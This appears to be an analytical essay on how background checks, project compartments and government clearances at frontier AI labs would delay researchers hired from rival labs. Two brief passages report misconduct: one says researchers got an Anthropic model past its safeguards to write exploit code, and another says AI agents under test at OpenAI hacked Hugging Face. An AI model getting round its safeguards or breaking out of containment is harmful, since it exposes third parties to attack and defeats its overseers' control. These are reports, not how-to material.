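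One of the act's rules could protect rival hires in particular. If a friend or colleague says something damaging in an interview, the agency can't report it unless it has tried to confirm it with a second source who has direct knowledge, or the first person is the best source available. Suppose Petra's old manager, furious about losing her to a competitor, tells the investigator that she is careless with secrets. Unless the manager is the best source available, the investigator would have to look for someone else with direct knowledge of how she handles them.

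Other laws keep private employers from doing some of what a government investigator can do. Federal law bars most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests, and disability law tightly restricts questions about mental health. In California, an employer can read an applicant's public posts but can't demand her passwords. The state also bans credit checks for most jobs but makes an exception for people who will have access to trade secrets, so a lab could probably look into Petra's debts.

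The Private SF-86 would also be weaker than the government's SF-86, even if it asked the same questions, because lying on it is less risky. Gekker and colleagues note that a false answer in government vetting can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. Someone who lies to an AI lab mostly risks being fired.

### Days, weeks or months

Commercial firms usually finish an ordinary check within a week or two, though paper court records or a slow foreign university can delay it. An adverse finding also adds time. Under California's Fair Chance Act, an employer that wants to withdraw an offer because of a conviction must give the applicant at least five business days to respond, and five more if she disputes the record and is gathering evidence. Most applicants never reach that stage, and their checks fit easily within a four-week notice period.

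Deeper checks take longer, mostly because they depend on when other people are available. Suppose Petra spends a week finding old addresses and travel dates for the questionnaire. An investigator then needs three weeks to interview her and five referees, and another week to write the report. If she resigned on the first day and served four weeks' notice, she would start one week later than she would without the check. If she waited for the result before resigning, she would start five weeks later. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a well-staffed private scheme might delay people by weeks rather than many months.

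A badly staffed scheme could be much slower. For example, if a lab had 2,000 employees, with 400 at SenL-5 and the rest at SenL-1, rescreening them at the intervals in the SL5 draft would take about 1,400 checks a year, or 28 a week. If the lab also doubled in size that year, it would have to check another 38 new hires a week.

New hires would face the longest wait if they arrived just after the scheme began. To vet all 2,000 people within the SL5 Task Force's six-month target for the switch, the lab would have to complete 77 checks a week. If it had hired only enough investigators for the routine 28 a week, the first round would take about 17 months. The lab would probably let existing staff keep working while they waited, since they already have access and stopping them would halt research. New hires wouldn't have access yet, so they would bear most of the delay unless the lab moved them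 up the queue or gave them provisional access.

A lab can avoid much of this by preparing early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include screening among the measures that labs are unlikely to set up quickly, and advise any lab that may need SL3 or above within several years to consider starting now. Gekker and colleagues think that a lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need government support. The SL5 Task Force is more hopeful and is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Either way, most people changing labs this winter shouldn't expect to face the heaviest vetting.

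### Would a rival hire's check be any different?

Most of the checks don't depend on the previous employer. A criminal records search works the same way for someone from OpenAI as for someone from a bank. Questions about foreign contacts depend on where a person has lived and whom they know. A researcher from Google DeepMind's London office might take longer to check than one already working in San Francisco, but so might anyone else arriving from London. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet settled how to screen non-US citizens, or staff in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard.

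Some parts of vetting should be easier for someone hired from a rival lab. Her identity and qualifications are simple to confirm, because her name is on papers and a hiring manager can often find a former colleague of hers at the new lab, given how many researchers move between the same few companies. That colleague may also be a friend, so a careful investigator would want to hear from someone else too.

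References from the old lab are harder to get. Many American employers confirm only a job title and dates, and a competitor has little reason to be more helpful. At SenL-4 and above, the investigator has to interview referees about character and reliability, and the people who know most about how Petra handles secrets are probably still at her old lab. They can say whether she is honest and careful, but they can't describe the confidential project on which she showed it. If they refuse to talk, the investigator may have to interview her PhD supervisor or an earlier employer, whose knowledge of her is years out of date.

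A rival hire is most likely to stand out when the lab asks about conflicts of interest. She may still own shares in her old company, perhaps worth more than her new salary, and her husband or flatmate may work there. The SL4 rules on relationships would require someone with the most sensitive access to disclose a partner at a competing lab if the relationship could create a conflict, and the security team would have to decide how to handle it. This will come up often in a city where AI researchers live together, socialize and marry one another. A sensible team would record the relationship, remind her what she can't discuss at home, and take no further action, though a nervous one might keep her off a project for months.

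The old employer could also slow a move, because SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that apply after they leave. If Petra's old lab had used the scheme, it might require her to keep reporting certain contacts or trips, or to sit through a long exit interview. In California it could hardly forbid her to join a competitor, since the state doesn't enforce noncompete agreements.

Earlier vetting might save some time, but probably less than it should. The screening rule in the SL5 draft doesn't provide for one lab to accept another's result. A lab might not trust a competitor's investigators, and might not want to tell a competitor whom it was about to hire. If an outside agency had prepared a report on Petra in California, she would have had the right to a copy and could show it to her new employer. The new lab would still want an up-to-date criminal check and its own interview. But she would already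 have her old addresses, travel dates and referees in one place, which could save her most of the week she would otherwise spend on the form.

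## How do closed compartments slow a newcomer?

Petra could pass every background check and still find most of the lab's important research closed to her. Even the strictest schemes vet people only occasionally, but each compartment has its own approved list, so she may need new permission whenever her work changes direction.

Petra has to know what to ask for before she can get that permission. Suppose another team has started training models in a way that makes their internals much harder to read. Her results would look strange for reasons she couldn't guess, and she might spend a month looking for a mistake in her own code. She wouldn't ask about the other project because she would never have heard of it, and the people on it may not know she exists.

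Software can help a little. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes AccessManager, an internal service where staff search for a resource and GPT-4 suggests a role that would let them use it. A person checks the suggestion, and some roles need several people's approval. Access expires after a set time, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. A tool like this helps a newcomer find a dataset that a colleague has mentioned, but if a lab keeps even a project's name secret, it has to leave that project out of the search results.

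An AI assistant that could search everything would be as useful to a thief as to a newcomer learning their way around. According to NDTV, a court filing in the recording-device case alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

Once Petra has heard of a project, she needs a sponsor on it who will say that she needs to know about it. Sponsoring her takes time, and the sponsor may be blamed if she is careless. A colleague who has been at the lab for three years knows whom to ask and has probably done that person a favour, but Petra may know only her own team and a few people who moved from her old lab before she did.

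She also misses what people pick up from conversation. *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay by an engineer who worked there from May 2024 until mid-2025, suggests how much a lab can depend on conversation. When he arrived and asked about the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him there wasn't one. Researchers mostly pursued their own ideas, and the best managers connected one effort to another. In a lab like that, a newcomer learns who is doing what mainly by talking to people.

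Labs duplicate work even without compartments. OpenAI's engineers largely shared one codebase, yet the same engineer saw three or four prototypes of Codex, the company's coding agent, and about half a dozen code libraries for jobs such as managing queues. OpenAI had roughly tripled in size in a year, to more than 3,000 people, which may explain much of the duplication.

A hire from a rival lab has an extra problem, because her old lab's failed experiments may be trade secrets. Petra could reveal that an idea failed at her old lab just by asking whether anyone at the new one has tried it. Her new colleagues also can't tell her what they have tried until she is on the right list. Someone arriving from a university would usually be freer to ask. But Petra has worked at a frontier lab, so she can guess what kinds of project a competitor is likely to have, which a new graduate would find much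 harder.

### Tents at OpenAI

The best-known example of compartments at a frontier lab is what OpenAI staff called "information tenting", which the Financial Times reported in July 2025. Only people cleared for a project could see its code and data or take part in conversations about it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* recounts that while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model in 2024, under the codename Strawberry, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. This rule was meant to keep a newcomer at the next desk from overhearing anything about the project.

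One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but that over time more people were getting access to only what they needed. The system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. These articles all draw on the same Financial Times report, so their agreement adds little evidence, and none of them gives a figure for the time lost.

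OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any one incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. But the Financial Times reported that the clampdown sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* also noted this.

The later loosening probably added paperwork, because a lab that admits people topic by topic makes many small decisions about each person instead of the one large decision it makes under "everything or nothing". Petra would be better off with the small decisions as long as someone makes them quickly.

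The engineer who wrote the essay worked at OpenAI for much of this period and called it very secretive. He said he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and that different Slack workspaces had different permissions. Yet when the Codex team needed help to meet its launch date, it asked the managers of ChatGPT's engineers, and two experienced people were ready to start the next day. They already worked at the company and were moving between products, so their quick transfer doesn't show how long a new researcher would have waited to join Strawberry.

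In November 2026, Reuters described much more open access to code at OpenAI. According to the version NDTV carried, five people familiar with the company's practices said it stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub. The company replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main one doesn't contain model weights or other critical details of its models.

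Both accounts could be true. A lab can restrict access to its most valuable project and leave nearly everything else in an undivided, shared codebase. Petra might then be able to read the code for dozens of projects in her first week, but not for the one she came to work on. Reuters' sources thought the density of the shared code had once deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it. A newcomer can use agents too, so the shared code may be more useful to Petra than it was to earlier arrivals.

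Competition probably explains some of the unevenness. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Independent researchers also found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

OpenAI has been trying to catch up. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* also describes an internal "code red" that mobilised more than 250 people.

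In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tighter security in the places where it trains and tests models. OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own AI systems, after agents it was testing had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the paused experiments delayed veterans and newcomers alike, so we shouldn't attribute the cost and delays to compartments. But the company also cut back standing privileges, meaning access that stays on whether or not anyone is using it. If the cuts extend to staff accounts, people will have to request access more often, and this will affect newcomers most because they need the most new access.

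### From a manager's favour to a sealed room

The RAND benchmark for algorithmic insights shows how much further a lab could go. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through every security level. The data researcher described earlier asks how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data.

At SL2, a newcomer who needs information from another team asks her manager, who asks that team's lead, and the lead sends a summary. The boundary between the teams depends on habit and managers' judgement. If the two managers get on well, she might have her answer that afternoon.

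SL3 makes the arrangement formal. Each compartment gets a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, such as ALPINE for the training recipe and SUMMIT for the data. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they join, and the computer system enforces the list of who has access. The owner of ALPINE has to authorise the summary, and someone inside ALPINE writes it. Sending it to SUMMIT sets off an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

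At SL3, a newcomer who asks around to learn what exists could look like a spy collecting material from one compartment after another.

At SL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the request, and each compartment has its own encryption keys. The researcher's copy of the summary carries a unique mark so that security staff can trace a leak to her. If she writes a document that draws on the summary, the system tags it and restricts where she can send it, so Petra could have trouble sharing her own notes with her team. SL4 also bans AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's local systems. Unless the lab runs its own assistant inside the protected network, the ban would affect a newcomer more than most, because she has an unfamiliar codebase to learn.

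By SL5 the researcher can't contact anyone in ALPINE, because she doesn't know who works there. Her request goes through administrators who may see that it exists but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary in a secure area, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a fixed meeting point. A quick follow-up question would presumably go through the same process.

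People in the most sensitive SL5 compartments work in only one compartment at a time. To move to another, they need a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period, whose length Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't specify. Someone hired from a rival lab would therefore have to choose their first project carefully, when they know least about the alternatives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the rule particularly challenging for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

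The specialists who advised RAND argued about productivity but strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartments. They agreed less about soundproofed and electronically shielded rooms. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence work thought them essential against foreign states.

Of the 20 participants, RAND lists one as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, against four in security engineering and four in security leadership. The panel was well placed to judge how secrets get out, but much less so to judge how a year of working in closed compartments would affect someone's research. RAND didn't try to measure that effect.

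### Four approvals

Delays can add up even when everyone is reasonable. Suppose Petra needs approval from her manager, the project's lead, the security team and a lawyer who checks that the project isn't too close to her old one. Each takes five working days. If one refuses, she narrows her request and sends it back the same day.

| Order of approvals | No refusal | Third approver refuses, then reconsiders alone | Third approver refuses, and all four start again |
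|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 20 working days | 25 working days | 35 working days |
| All at the same time | 5 working days | 10 working days | 10 working days |

Asking everyone at once cuts the wait from four weeks to one. A refusal also sets Petra back much less, because she hears about it in the first week instead of the third.

Even infrequent refusals can add delay. If each of the four approvers independently refuses one request in ten, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If every refusal sends a revised request back to all four, with the same odds, the average wait is about 26 working days when they decide in turn and just under eight when they decide together.

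The wait is longer when a newcomer doesn't know which compartments exist. Say Petra's work depends on three compartments, and she learns of each only after joining the one before. If the approvers for each compartment all act at the same time, she waits a week for each compartment, or three weeks in total. With a full list on her first day, she could have requested all three at once and waited one week. If the approvers act in turn, she waits 12 weeks instead of four.

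A colleague transferring from another team might need the same four approvals, but he can keep working on his old project while he waits. Petra can't do the same because her old project belongs to a competitor.

### Did secrecy slow the Manhattan Project?

People who think compartments damage research often point to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, limited workers to the information they needed. They could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). The civilian committee that oversaw the uranium work from 1940 already required strict compartments before Groves took over, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

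Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, was the major exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia because he thought hard problems needed open discussion. He wanted to keep the laboratory as much like an academic community as possible, and partly succeeded, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Scientists with a white badge, the highest grade, could attend his lectures on the project's progress and main difficulties. A person's job usually determined their badge.

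A senior physicist arriving at Los Alamos went through one check, which often took several weeks, and could then hear about problems across the laboratory. Under the upper RAND levels, Petra would also go through a check, but would then wait separately for access to each compartment. Los Alamos could be this open internally partly because it was so closed to the outside world, with a guarded fence and censors who read the mail. A lab in the middle of San Francisco would find it hard to isolate itself that way.

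Information sometimes crossed between sites as well. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that while Los Alamos was still being prepared, his group sent him to Chicago to learn everything he could about the bomb so that his colleagues could start building equipment before they moved.

Groves also relaxed his own rules on personnel. In February 1943 he appointed Oppenheimer, who had past links with communist organizations, on an interim clearance. That July he ordered full clearance despite a security officer's doubts. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Groves later recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

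Goldberg (1995) notes in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists at Los Alamos designed and built the weapons almost from scratch in less than three years. That doesn't settle whether compartments slowed the project, because there was no second project without them to compare it with. Defenders of secrecy can say that the bomb was built even though most of the workforce didn't know what it was making. But Goldberg also points out that the scientists' work was only one of many critical parts. Much of the rest was building and running enormous plants, which is easier to divide into tasks that people can do without knowing the purpose. Petra's work is much more like designing the bomb, and the people who did that were given the exception.

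The closest thing to a measurement comes from a computing group that Feynman ran, whose staff didn't know what their calculations were for. After he got permission to tell them, their output rose tenfold and they found ways to work on several problems at once, according to Shortform's *Richard Feynman, The Manhattan Project, and a New World*. An article from Los Alamos National Laboratory doesn't mention secrecy, but says that Feynman helped cut the time for each calculation from three months to less than three weeks, more than a fourfold gain. The two figures are compatible if several calculations ran at once.

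The story doesn't show how much secrecy slows work, because the group gained a new manager and better methods along with a new sense of purpose, and nobody kept a comparison group uninformed. The staff also hadn't known the aim of their own work, whereas Petra would know hers and lack the details of her neighbours' work. It is very hard to believe that lacking those details alone would cause a tenfold loss.

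Openness at Los Alamos also had a drawback. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division, passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. With tighter compartments, he would probably have had less to pass on, but they could not have kept the implosion design from him because he worked on it himself.

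## Would government security clearances delay rival hires further?

If American AI labs needed security clearances for their researchers, a researcher would probably face one long wait, then might be able to move between labs within days. A clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information, and one agency will often accept another's. For example, when Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos, the Americans accepted the approval of British security officials without investigating him again.

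### What US rules require now

As of December 2026, no published US rule requires a private lab's staff to hold clearances just because they work on frontier models. They need one only if their work involves classified information, usually under a government contract. Such contracts are becoming more common. In May 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An engineer who maintains a model on one of those networks would need a clearance. Colleagues training the next model at the company's own offices generally wouldn't, and neither would Petra.

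Some safety researchers could be exceptions. Someone who tests whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon may need classified information to check its answers.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days, or until about early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, sharing threat intelligence and securing data centres. A lab can decline, and an agency can form a partnership without vetting anybody. President Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, which could contain terms about staff that outsiders can't see.

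The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is about controlling models. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Vetting and clearances aren't among these four layers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the commitments are voluntary. The signatories do accept that it "may make sense" to turn them into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

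The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The administration hadn't published it by 9 September, when advocates called for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release it. Only the companies and the government know whether the framework contains conditions on who may work with a model.

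In Congress, a provision drafted for the Intelligence Authorization Act would have the government write an "AI Security Playbook" covering insider threats, model weights and clearance decisions, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs. Officials would consult AI developers on it. The playbook could shape later rules, but it wouldn't oblige a lab to clear anyone.

### Who wants clearances at labs?

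Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for government security clearances at AI labs. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that keeping the most advanced AI from China would take clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom for staff to leave. He expected the government to become deeply involved in the leading project by 2027 or 2028. Limits on leaving would affect rival hires far more than any background check, because they could stop staff from moving at all.

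Later proposals are milder. RAND's benchmark reserves clearances or their equivalent for SL5, and the SL5 Task Force hasn't decided how large a role the government should play. Gekker and colleagues, who developed their agenda with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, want labs and governments to build vetting together that is "adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities". This vetting could be quite different from an ordinary clearance.

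An article in Just Security proposes an intermediate arrangement in which the government would investigate the person, keep any counterintelligence findings to itself and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This might avoid a problem in California, where a suspected agent can ask for a copy of the report on her. For its most sensitive jobs, the lab could adapt the guidelines the government uses to decide on clearances. The article also suggests that Congress could override California's procedural rules for a narrow set of AI jobs.

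I think the best argument for involving the government is that it has records nobody else can search. A private investigator can talk to Petra's former landlord, but can't find out whether a foreign intelligence officer has been discussing her.

### How Petra would get one

Petra can't apply for a clearance herself. According to Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor her, and her duties have to require classified information. This is a problem for a lab that wants cleared staff to protect its own research. Even a secret training method worth billions of dollars is only a trade secret unless the government classifies it, and guarding trade secrets isn't grounds for a clearance. The government would have to classify some of the lab's work, bring it under a classified contract or create a new kind of vetting.

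The lab also needs its own "facility clearance". It can't nominate itself, so an agency or a cleared contractor has to show that the lab needs classified information for a particular contract. The lab then has 20 days to submit its ownership chart, a certificate about foreign interests and a list of its key managers, according to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the process, also examines parent companies and investors, so a lab with large foreign shareholders could expect a lot of questions. DCSA aims to finish vetting 90% of cases within 14 days of receiving the papers.

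The Pentagon has begun to relax the sponsorship rule for a few companies. In September 2026 it opened a three-year pilot that lets it sponsor a company for a Top Secret facility clearance before the company has a classified contract, according to Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances*. The first round is for technology to counter uncrewed systems at sea, so it won't help an AI lab protect its research, but a similar program for labs would remove one of the main obstacles.

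Once Petra has a sponsor, she fills in the government's questionnaire and gives her fingerprints. Officials run quick checks on her identity, citizenship, credit and criminal record, and may then grant an interim clearance, the government's version of provisional access. An investigator reviews her records and interviews her and people who know her. Finally, an adjudicator weighs the file against national guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and money troubles, and decides whether she is eligible.

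The checks continue through automated "continuous vetting", which looks for signs of trouble such as arrests, suspicious payments or unexplained foreign travel. It has largely replaced the practice of reinvestigating people every five to ten years. Petra also has to report certain changes in her life herself.

Even a Top Secret clearance doesn't entitle her to see everything marked Top Secret. Someone still has to confirm that she needs to know the particular information. At a lab with compartments, she would complete the government process and then start requesting access to projects, like everyone else.

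### Eight months for Top Secret

DCSA gave an advisory committee its latest processing times for industry applicants in September 2026. ClearanceJobs reported the figures, which are averages in days across all cases.

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

More than half of the wait for a clearance comes after the investigator has finished. Hiring more investigators would therefore do little to shorten it for someone like Petra unless the government also hired more adjudicators or automated more of their decisions.

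Other official figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts the government-wide time at 148 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, and 85 days for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret. Those figures are for January to March 2026, cover government employees as well as contractors, and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The council's targets are 75 days for high-risk positions and 40 days for moderate-risk ones.

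Clearances had been getting slower for years. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of first-time Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. The improvement since then looks real, but the data are poor. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by the congressional watchdog GAO, found significant reliability problems in them. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* notes that the council changed one quarter's figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without mentioning it. For a researcher at a private lab, 243 days is the best single estimate, because it covers industry applicants and includes the slow cases.

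The queue is also growing again. DCSA had about 98,000 investigations pending in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the April to June quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). If the frontier labs sent 10,000 people for clearance at once, they would lengthen that queue by only about 7%, but those people would still have to wait in it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that even the federal cybersecurity agency had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September.

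About 80% of people who go through government vetting start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council, though only around half of agencies had supplied data. Preliminary decisions took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 for moderate-risk ones in the April to June quarter. The council acknowledges that many agencies don't report these times and that the rest measure them in different ways, so Petra could wait longer for one.

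According to *Interim Security Clearance*, a guide from a recruitment site, an interim clearance normally can't last more than a year, and an interim Secret clearance doesn't cover Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the category for nuclear weapons information. A researcher who needs it to test a model's knowledge of bomb design might have to wait for her final clearance, even though hers is one of the few safety jobs that already clearly need one.

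### When a clearance moves with the person

Agencies generally have to accept one another's clearance decisions, a practice known as reciprocity. The government uses the term "Transfer of Trust" for the move of someone it has already vetted to a new organisation at the same level or a lower one. Within the Department of War, DCSA was recently approving these transfers in no more than two days on average, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

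Suppose Petra is a US citizen and her new project requires a Top Secret clearance. Both labs have facility clearances, her notice period is four weeks, and her new lab takes a week to admit her to a compartment once she is cleared. Her wait depends almost entirely on whether her old lab already put her through the clearance process.

| Event | Petra has no clearance | Petra has a Top Secret clearance |
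|---|---|---|
| Accepts the offer; lab starts any paperwork | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Starts at the new lab | Day 28 | Day 28 |
| New lab can use her clearance | Day 243 | Day 30 |
| Joins her first compartment | Day 250 | Day 37 |

Without a clearance, she gets to the restricted work about seven months later. An interim clearance could shorten that delay. If the lab required a final clearance before she started, she could give notice on day 243 and would arrive on day 271.

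Reciprocity wouldn't save most people enough time to make up for that first wait. In the earlier example, a deep private check delayed Petra's start by five weeks if she waited for the result before resigning. A first Top Secret clearance would keep her from restricted work for about 31 weeks after she starts. If each later move delays her by two days instead of five weeks, she would have to work at seven labs before the clearance saved her any time, and hardly anyone moves that often.

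But the timing of the wait matters. Suppose the labs cleared their safety researchers during 2027, and one lab pulled well ahead in 2028. Researchers at other labs could join it almost at once, because they had already waited for clearance when less was at stake. If the leading lab required clearances only after pulling ahead, the same researchers would lose most of a year when their help was most urgent.

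A clearance scheme covering all the leading labs could even favour rival hires over other outsiders. Someone from a competitor would usually have a clearance already, while a new graduate or a university professor probably wouldn't, so a manager who needed somebody next month would have a good reason to recruit from a rival.

For the quick transfer to work, the new lab needs a facility clearance and a classified job for Petra. If her old lab cleared her only to Secret, a Top Secret job would mean more investigation. An interim clearance may not transfer at all. Agencies can also have their own requirements, such as a polygraph test, and Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another won't. If Petra's brother works in Beijing, for instance, the agency sponsoring her new project might review her case again.

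Continuous vetting can also delay a move. LaToya Coleman of the defence contractor MANTECH told the advisory committee in September that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from starting new positions, according to ExecutiveGov. An alert doesn't necessarily mean the person has done anything wrong, but someone has to investigate it, and companies can't reliably predict how long that will take. The number of alerts awaiting investigation at DCSA tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

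Reciprocity also passes on mistakes. Fuchs was already giving secrets to the Soviet Union when he arrived in the United States, but the Americans had relied on a British check that missed it. A lab that accepted every cleared researcher without asking its own questions would run the same risk. A clearance also would not show whether Petra had kept files from her last employer.

### Power over staff, and people who can't get one

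If every leading lab required clearances, the government could shut a researcher out of restricted work at all of them by revoking her clearance, whereas a lab that fires her can't stop a competitor from hiring her. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely second-guess a decision to refuse or revoke one.

Presidents can use their power over clearances against critics. In an April 2025 memorandum, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked. A lab that depended on cleared staff would have good reason to worry about what its researchers said in public.

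This matters a lot for safety researchers, some of whom change jobs because they disagree with how a lab or a government is handling AI. Federal law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report to Congress or an inspector general, but it doesn't protect someone who takes classified information to a newspaper. If the government classified more of a lab's research, a researcher would have fewer ways to warn the public about it, though a clearance would let her discuss classified threats directly with officials.

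People who aren't US citizens would face a much bigger obstacle than an eight-month wait, because only citizens can get an ordinary clearance, with rare exceptions for limited access. Permanent residents usually have to wait five years before applying for citizenship. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to research cited by Just Security. Many of them are citizens, so a clearance rule would exclude less than 70%, but it could still keep many good researchers out of a lab's most important work.

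A private equivalent of a government clearance could be open to foreign researchers, with checks that look at each person's contacts and conduct instead of just their nationality. But unless labs accepted each other's checks, a researcher who moved might have to repeat them all.

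## What happened when foreign staff at Anthropic lost access to new models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government used export law, rather than security clearances, to bar foreign researchers from two AI models. Export law mostly governs what companies may send abroad, but the government applied it to people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. For the 18 days the order lasted, Anthropic needed a government licence to let a foreign researcher use its latest models, even one it trusted completely.

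### From the letter to the reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

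The government's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before releasing either model to any foreign person "wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The company could face financial and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

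Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". The company called the order a misunderstanding and said other public models could find the same flaws. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said officials had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

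Staff had little idea what was going on. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* reports that the White House had given executives less than 90 minutes to remove the models, and that managers' explanations kept changing. Some employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access, and others later heard that someone had found a serious vulnerability.

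Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June. Anthropic's foreign employees, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, foreign researchers at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was built for the public. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the terms again. He ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

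### Did safety work stop?

There is no public count of the employees affected. Anthropic had roughly 3,000 staff at the time, according to New York Times reporting reposted in longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026). Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* described many of them as foreign nationals.

Figures for the whole field give only a rough idea of how many Anthropic staff lost access. A July 2023 estimate held that about 70% of leading researchers were born or educated abroad. Just Security also cites the research group MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures include people who had become US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover,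 and leave out the lawyers, salespeople and managers who make up much of a company's payroll.

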